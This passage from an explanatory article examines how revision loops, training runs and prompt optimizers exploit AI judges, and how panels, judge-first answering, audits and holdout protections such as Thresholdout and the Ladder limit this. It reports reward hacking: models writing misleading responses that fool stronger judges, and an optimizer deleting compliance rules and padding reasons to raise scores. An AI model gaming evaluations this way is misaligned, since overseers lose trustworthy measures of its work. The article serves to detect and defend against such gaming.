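| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

The 55% comes from the training run where the panel did best, and the average over three runs was 65%. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. After training, each judge was so easy to fool that the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers even if the judges' errors had been independent. Shared errors made more difference before training, when they nearly doubled the panel's rate of accepting wrong answers.

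When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges on the panel, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy didn't change. Training on the average of several judges can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators at first became more accurate at grade-school math, but with further training its accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise.

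Zhou also tried a unanimous panel on programs from a model without any such training, a setup closer to a revision loop or best-of-n. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the programs, and unit tests identified about 70 wrong ones in each of three runs. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 25.7%. All three accepted 16.4%, which is 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two of the judges were Qwen models, and one of those had written the programs, so a more varied panel might have done better.

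The panel still helped. It accepted about one in six wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted about one in four. But most of the programs were wrong to begin with, so many of the accepted ones were still broken. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 39% of the programs that Qwen3-8B accepted were broken, as were at least 30% of those that the whole panel accepted. The panel, which had to be unanimous to accept a program, also rejected at least 13% of the working ones.

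Similar results exist for prose. Li and colleagues studied AI peer review and found that score gains from superficial rewording partly carried over to other reviewer models.

Zhou argues that no sensible way of combining verdicts escapes this problem. The argument covers every monotone rule, meaning one where an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, unanimity and weighted averages with a passing mark are all monotone. It rests on three assumptions:

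1. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers depend on a common signal, $s$, which is how plausible the answer looks.
2. For each judge $i$, the probability of accepting a wrong answer, $q_i(s)$, never falls as $s$ rises.
3. Once $s$ is fixed, the judges decide independently.

If the rule accepts an answer that every judge accepts, the panel's probability of accepting a wrong answer is at least

$$q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_J(s).$$

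If three judges would each independently accept a plausible wrong answer 95% of the time, a panel that requires unanimity still accepts it about 86% of the time. As each judge's probability of accepting the answer approaches 1, so does the panel's.

The third assumption favors the panel, because any further dependence between the judges would make unanimous mistakes more common. The first assumption is the questionable one, because a judge that runs the program or checks a summary against the data sheet responds to more than plausibility, and its rejection can stop an answer that looks perfect to the other judges. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a generator writes wrong answers that are plausible enough to fool every judge, which only measurements like the 16.4% can show.

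Disagreement among judges can't reveal a shared error either. If three judges all give a summary an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou got much better results by having the judge first solve the problem and write down its own answer. The judge then compares that answer with the candidate's and accepts the candidate only if the two match.

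On 128 grade-school math problems, requiring the judge to commit to an answer before it could use the candidate reduced Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, from 0.719 to 0.012. The wrong answers came from the model after self-play training. The prompt that produced the 0.719 rate had already told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject when unsure, so the instruction to recompute was not enough. The same method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate to 0.035.

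The method works because an independent judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - \text{judge's accuracy on these problems}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could use its normal reasoning, so the measured rate could be at most 7%. It was lower than that because two wrong solutions often give different numbers.

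The gain was smaller for best-of-16 selection of programs, which involved no training. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the judge–truth gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the gap was nearly the same, at 0.225. The gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong and so gave it nothing reliable to compare the candidate with.

Matching is also harder for programs. Two math answers match if they are the same number, but two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge still has to decide whether the candidate is correct. To check whether the judges' own solutions had been too sketchy, Zhou required complete, runnable programs. The gap for Qwen3-8B hardly changed, at 0.231.

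An essay or a product summary has no single answer to match. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but hasn't tried this. For the vacuum summary, a judge with the data sheet could list the facts in it before reading the draft, then reject any figure that isn't on the list.

The method works best when the judge is much stronger than the generator, but if the judge solves 93% of the problems and the generator about 20%, the user would do better to take the judge's answer and ignore the generator. The method is more useful when the two are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes, because a match between their answers is then evidence that the answer is correct. The check is less reliable if they tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might.

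### Stronger judges

A stronger judge usually reduces the exploitation, as Qwen3-8B did when used as the judge in Zhou's best-of-16 experiment. The most detailed evidence comes from training, which optimizes against a judge more strongly than a few rounds of revision do.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math with a judge's verdict as the reward. The table gives the results for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems at the start. Wang set each judge's passing mark so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

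| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers and reduced accuracy less. But size was a poor predictor across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did worse on accuracy than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and accepted about as many wrong answers. How well a judge separated right from wrong answers before training was a better predictor than size.

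Even the best judge in the table accepted three times as many wrong answers by the end of training, and the model trained with it solved no more problems than before. Training on the correct answers didn't clearly help this model either, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points from training on correct answers but showed no clear gain with any judge. All the judges in the study were small and gave a verdict without reasoning first.

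Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether having judges reason before scoring helps prevent exploitation. They trained judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score well with those judges. Judges that scored an answer immediately led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the judges' scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Models trained with judges that reasoned first also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

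When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had achieved this apparent success by learning to write misleading responses. These fooled the reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Training against a better judge had produced exploits that also worked on stronger judges. A revision loop optimizes less against its judge than 1,000 steps of training do, so it may never produce such responses, but the result shows that a stronger model's approval isn't proof of a good answer.

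A stronger judge also can't make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold and found that the information a judge received mattered more than the choice of judge. No judge can determine from the vacuum summary alone whether anyone measured the 98%.

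## How can a user tell that a loop has exploited its judge?

A user can measure the improvement again in ways the loop couldn't influence. If new scores from the same judge, a second judge and human raters all show a much smaller gain than the loop recorded, the loop mostly raised the score rather than improving the text. Each check removes a different kind of error, so one is rarely enough. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort, because a gain that disappears when the same judge scores the text again doesn't need to be tested with human raters.

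### Checks that need only the same judge

The easiest check is to score the unedited first draft several more times, which shows how much scores move when nothing has changed. *Review Arcade* found this way that scores rose for 27% of papers without an edit. If the loop accepted only drafts with low scores, rescoring also corrects the starting score, because these drafts tend to score higher the second time.

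Without this baseline, a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of an edit with ordinary variation. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, makes this point about rewriting web pages so that AI search engines will cite them. In one study that Martinez reviews, the lists of sources that engines cited on different days overlapped by only about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical lists. Lists from the same day differed about as much. A page could therefore gain a citation overnight regardless of what its owner had changed. That study suggests seven or eight repetitions per question as a starting point, but Martinez recommends repeating until the margin of error is small enough.

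A user can also score the winning text again with fresh calls to the judge. In the earlier score model, $s = q + b + e$ (quality, preference and noise), each fresh call draws new noise that is zero on average, so rescoring removes the luck that helped the text win. It doesn't remove the preference $b$, which depends on the text and the judge and is therefore the same in every call.

Suppose a recorded score is the sum of the answer's quality $q$, the judge's repeatable bias $b$ and random error $e$, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If a program keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the winner's recorded score is about 3.06 points above average, with 1.02 points from each part. Scoring the winner again with fresh calls to the judge reduces the lead to 2.04 points, half of which is still bias. Averaging a thousand fresh calls would measure that lead more precisely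 but would not remove the bias.

The user shouldn't pick a new winner from the fresh scores, because that would start the selection again. If the judge had access to earlier rounds during the loop, fresh calls remove the effect of that history as well as the noise. That effect seems to have caused much of the inflation in the essay experiment with GPT-3.5. If the judge gives the same reply every time, repeated calls can't reveal that it misread this particular text.

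A check that takes more compute is to rerun the revisions without feedback. The generator gets the same tasks and number of rounds, but only a bare request to improve its draft. Scoring both sets of revisions afresh shows how much of the gain depends on the judge's comments and selection. In Kumar and colleagues' test of formatting instructions, a bare request did almost as well as comments from an informed judge.

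### Checks from outside the loop

A held-out judge, preferably from another model family, can detect text that suits only the first judge. If it finds no improvement, the recorded gain probably came from the first judge's own preferences. If it does find one, that is weaker evidence of a real improvement, because judges share errors, as Zhou found with panels. A small gain on the second judge's scale may also mean only that this judge rarely gives extreme scores. Counting how often it prefers the revision to the first draft avoids this problem.

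A judge is no longer held out once developers use its scores to choose between versions. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search systems, argues that developers can build any safeguard in the evaluator into the system being evaluated. In its extreme example, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score. The essay also reports that using an AI judge to reorder search results improves them according to human assessors. So a system built with a judge can be better even though the judge can no longer rank such systems fairly.

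Hidden answers and executable checks are easy to run, but somebody has to write them. For code, these are unit tests hidden from the generator. For the vacuum summary, a program could compare every figure with the data sheet. Style wouldn't affect the result, but the program would miss anything it doesn't test, such as a dropped qualification.

The most expensive check is to have people rate a sample of the texts. The raters should not know which version came from the loop, and they should see the versions in random order. If the ratings of two versions of a text differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, measuring the average difference to within $\pm h$ with 95% confidence takes about

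$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

texts. With a $\sigma$ of 12 points, a margin of 3 points takes about 60 texts and a margin of 1 point about 550. People can thus confirm a large gain quite cheaply but not a small one.

### An invented audit

In this invented audit, an online shop runs a revision loop on 200 product summaries whose first drafts scored below 70 out of 100. The judge comments on each draft without access to earlier rounds. After five revisions, the program returns the highest-scoring of the six versions. The shop also has the generator revise the same first drafts five times without feedback, and keeps the last version of each.

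| Average score | First drafts | Revised without feedback | Loop's winners | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the loop | 60 | – | 80 | 20 |
| Fresh calls to the same judge | 62 | 67 | 75 | 13 |
| Held-out judge | 61 | 65 | 68 | 7 |
| People | 60 | 63 | 64 | 4 |

When the first judge rescores the texts in fresh calls, the gain falls from 20 points to 13. Two of the lost points come from the first drafts, which entered the loop partly because chance had lowered their scores, and five come from the winners, whose scores chance had raised. The gain is 7 points in the held-out judge's scores, so about 6 of the 13 probably reflect preferences peculiar to the first judge. It is 4 points in people's ratings, which suggests that the two judges share errors worth another 3. This division is approximate because it assumes that both judges and the people use the 100-point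 scale in the same way.

The people rated 60 of the 200 products. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in their ratings runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the summaries probably improved. But they rated the revisions made without feedback only one point lower than the loop's winners, well within the margin of error, so the shop has evidence that revision helped but not that the judge's comments did.

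The judge–truth gap grew from 2 points for the first drafts (62 minus 60) to 11 for the winners (75 minus 64). It was 4 points for revisions made without feedback, so most of the growth came from the judge's comments and the selection.

Finally, a program looks for figures that aren't in the data sheets. It finds them in 2% of the first drafts, 3% of the revisions without feedback and 15% of the winners. The shop now knows what to fix. It couldn't have learned this from the averages alone, because a real average improvement can include 30 summaries with unsupported claims.

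### What happens to a test set after many uses

An audit is most reliable the first time it is run. A developer who repeats it after every change and keeps the changes that improve its result is optimizing against the audit. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces the problem with a cartoon about testing jelly beans of many colors for a link with acne. If there is no link and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

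Correcting for 20 planned tests is easy. It is much harder when the tests are adaptive, meaning that each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the danger with data that contained no pattern at all. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every record one of two labels at random. No method can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. Half of the records formed a training set and half a holdout, a test set kept aside. The simulated analyst took three steps:

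1. Measure the correlation between each attribute and the label in both halves.
2. Keep the attributes whose correlations have the same sign in both halves and are at least one standard deviation from zero (0.01).
3. Predict each label by a vote among the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set.

The holdout then showed an accuracy of over 63%. About 5% of the attributes, or roughly 500 of 10,000, pass the second step by chance. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but a vote combines these small correlations. With 500 attributes, the total leans toward the right label by about $0.015 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.34$ standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%.

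The same can happen with a prompt. A developer who tests hundreds of small edits on the same 200 tasks and combines those that help may get a large gain on those tasks and none on others.

### Limiting what the test set reveals

Feedback from a test set does less damage if it contains less information. Suppose that the test set has a probability of at most $\beta$ of being misleading about any one candidate chosen in advance. After $k$ bits of feedback, the developer's method can have arrived at no more than $2^k$ different candidates. As Dwork and colleagues show, the probability of a misleading result for the next candidate is therefore at most

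$$2^k \beta.$$

For example, with 2,000 test tasks scored between 0 and 1, the probability that the average for one fixed candidate is off by more than 0.05 is at most $2e^{-10}$, or about 0.00009. After five yes-or-no answers, the bound is 32 times as high, or 0.3%. If the answers are instead five whole-number percentages, they contain about 33 bits, and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

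Dwork and colleagues turned the idea of limited feedback into a method called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. The developer submits a candidate, and the program measures it on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the results are close, the program returns only the training result. The developer learns that the holdout roughly agrees, and nothing more.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget.
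4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out the exact holdout result by probing the threshold. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout if few of them use any of the budget. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. When 20 attributes were informative, the analyst still built a good predictor.

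*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so participants learn nothing from small, lucky gains.

One test of the Ladder used an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote among them. On an ordinary leaderboard with $n$ test items, $k$ submissions can inflate the score in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would produce a score of 61% accuracy on 4,000 yes-or-no items. With the Ladder, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of $\log(k)/n$.

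A practical version of the Ladder uses one standard error of the difference as its margin. For the shop's 200 products and a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin is about 0.85 points. A developer would have to ignore any smaller gain.

The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set then has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten parallel optimization runs weaken the protection in much the same way if their developers share results.

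Repeated testing doesn't always cause much harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from a real competition with 200 teams and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule. But an automated optimizer can submit far more often than a person and may react to every small change in score.

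### Why a protected test set can still be wrong

These guarantees cover sampling error, the difference between the average on the test tasks and the average over all tasks of the same kind. When an AI judge does the scoring, the average over all tasks is

$$E[s] = E[q] + E[b].$$

A larger or better protected test set brings the measured average closer to this sum, but the sum still includes the judge's average bias $E[b]$. In the invented audit, the judge would score the winners at about 75 no matter how many products the shop tested, while people would score them at about 64. The guarantees also assume that later tasks resemble the test tasks, which may not be true when the shop starts selling a new kind of product, such as lawnmowers.

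Wrong reference answers cause the same problem. In a legal review system that Wahi ran, a software error marked some contracts as compliant although the human reviewers' comments described violations. When the system correctly reported missing tax clauses, it lost points. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. This deletion would also have raised the score on a perfectly protected test set with the same wrong labels.

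In a companion paper, Wahi distinguishes new tasks from new evaluators. New tasks scored by the same judge can reveal that a system memorized old cases, but not that it uses a trick that works on every task. A new judge can reveal the trick, but a careful audit also needs new tasks to detect failures outside the old cases.

### When the loop rewrites a prompt

Prompt optimization loops revise a system's standing instructions instead of a single answer. A program tries new versions of a prompt on a set of tasks and keeps the one that scores best. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) audits one case in unusual detail. The agent, which used GPT-5.4, searched documents and wrote reports with citations. Two smaller OpenAI models judged whether the answer was right, whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. GPT-5.5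 read these assessments and rewrote the agent's prompts.

The optimizer produced six new candidates. On the 24 validation tasks used to choose among them, the best candidate raised the score by 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 tasks about new topics, it raised the score by 0.079. Two more runs gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation tasks, but 0.130 and 0.112 on new topics. All three runs improved scores on new topics, but the validation gains were 1.3 to 2.6 times as large.

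Nearly half the text of the winning prompts was a list of training questions with their answers, which seemed to explain the excess score. Yet the prompts gained only 0.090 on those questions, about as much as on new topics. The validation tasks also shared no topics with the training tasks, so the memorized answers could hardly have helped there. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the excess came from choosing the best candidate on a few tasks with a noisy judge. An exploit that is obvious in the text may therefore add nothing to the score, and a user has to remove it and test again to find out.

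They also checked the judges. On 12 tasks, the gain was 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges, so there is no sign that it depended on OpenAI models judging one another. One of the researchers labeled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on factual support 80% of the time. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge was too lenient. This tests individual verdicts, but nobody had people compare reports written before and after the optimization, so it is unknown how much of a gain people would confirm.

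In another of their experiments, limiting feedback made the optimizer less effective. The gain on new topics averaged 0.075 when the optimizer received separate comments on each part of the score, but the new prompts did slightly worse than the original when it received only a single number. Scoring everything three times made results steadier but did not increase the gain. These averages are rough because they come from two runs each, but they suggest giving the optimizer detailed feedback on training tasks and very little on test tasks.

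An exploit in a reused prompt does more damage than one in a single answer because, as Wahi notes, it can affect a whole class of later outputs. If an optimizer adds "always give a measured performance figure" to the shop's prompt, the generator may invent figures for thousands of products, including ones the judge never scores.

People can read a prompt, compare versions and restore an old one, but reading a prompt isn't enough to predict its effects. Wahi describes an instruction that told an agent not to look for files when it had no access to them. The instruction fixed two of four failing cases when it was at the end of a section. A more forceful version with nearly the same content fixed all four when it was at the top.

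### A case from production

Wahi's report covers several months of prompt optimization for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. During that work, a placeholder replaced a judge's rubric, and the stated reasons were padded with the judge's preferred words. Both changes improved the measured result, and only a human audit caught the placeholder.

In a third failure, Wahi's team adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the reference ratings on 80% of 15 code directories, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15 and the judge's verdicts on them stayed the same, it agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

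Tuning isn't the only possible cause of the drop. A score of 80% on 15 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 96%, even for a judge that nobody tuned. The labels also differed, because senior engineers rated 15 directories and a model calibrated on their ratings labeled the other 39.

In response, the team limited the authority of every AI judge in the loop. For larger suites, a program splits the cases into fixed training and test sets. The models that diagnose failures and draft new instructions receive only training cases. After each round, the program reads the overall pass rate on the test set but none of the individual failures.

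Every proposed change then has to pass mechanical checks. A program rejects a change that adds more than one example or an instruction to read files or run commands, and it normally rejects one that makes more than two edits. It also rejects a change that breaks the format the software expects, as the placeholder did. An AI reviewer reads the remaining changes, but its approval can't reverse a mechanical rejection. If the training pass rate falls after a change, the program restores the old prompt.

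The team also adds canary cases with reference answers that honest analysis could not produce. A system that passes one has probably found the answer key, so the team investigates any perfect score.

In about 50 rounds of optimization, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those changes had passed both the mechanical checks and the AI reviewer but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The order of the checks also saves money. In one run with full records, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases took about 45 million.

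This is useful evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence about how well the safeguards work. It comes from one team and one model family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi's best evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases is a rise of 10.5 points on 19 test cases, or two more cases passed. The report doesn't compare the results with those of a loop that lacked the safeguards. The safeguards could also miss reasons padded with words the judge favors, because padding breaks no format and raises the measured pass rate. The AI reviewer might catch this, but it is also a judge and could be exploited too.

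### What a report should disclose

A reader can't interpret a judged result without knowing how much searching produced it. On two of the four benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, for instance, the judge that guided their system also supplied the reported scores. They disclose this, along with the size of their search, so a reader can treat those scores with more caution. A report of a judged result should state:

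- how many answers the generator sampled and how many rounds it ran, including runs that the developers discarded
- how many times the judge scored each version
- which model, prompt and rubric the judge used, and whether any of them changed
- what the judge could see, such as source documents and the full instructions
- what the judge and the generator remembered from earlier rounds
- how the program or a person chose the final version
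- whether the reported score comes from the loop or from fresh calls
- which outside checks the developers ran, and how often they had already used the same test set

In the invented audit, the generator revised each of 200 summaries five times, the judge scored each of the six versions once (1,200 calls), and the program returned the highest-scoring one. The judge received only the summary, with no memory of earlier calls, while the generator kept all earlier comments. The recorded gain was 20 points, compared with 13 from fresh judge calls and 4 from blinded human raters, on 60 products not previously used for testing.
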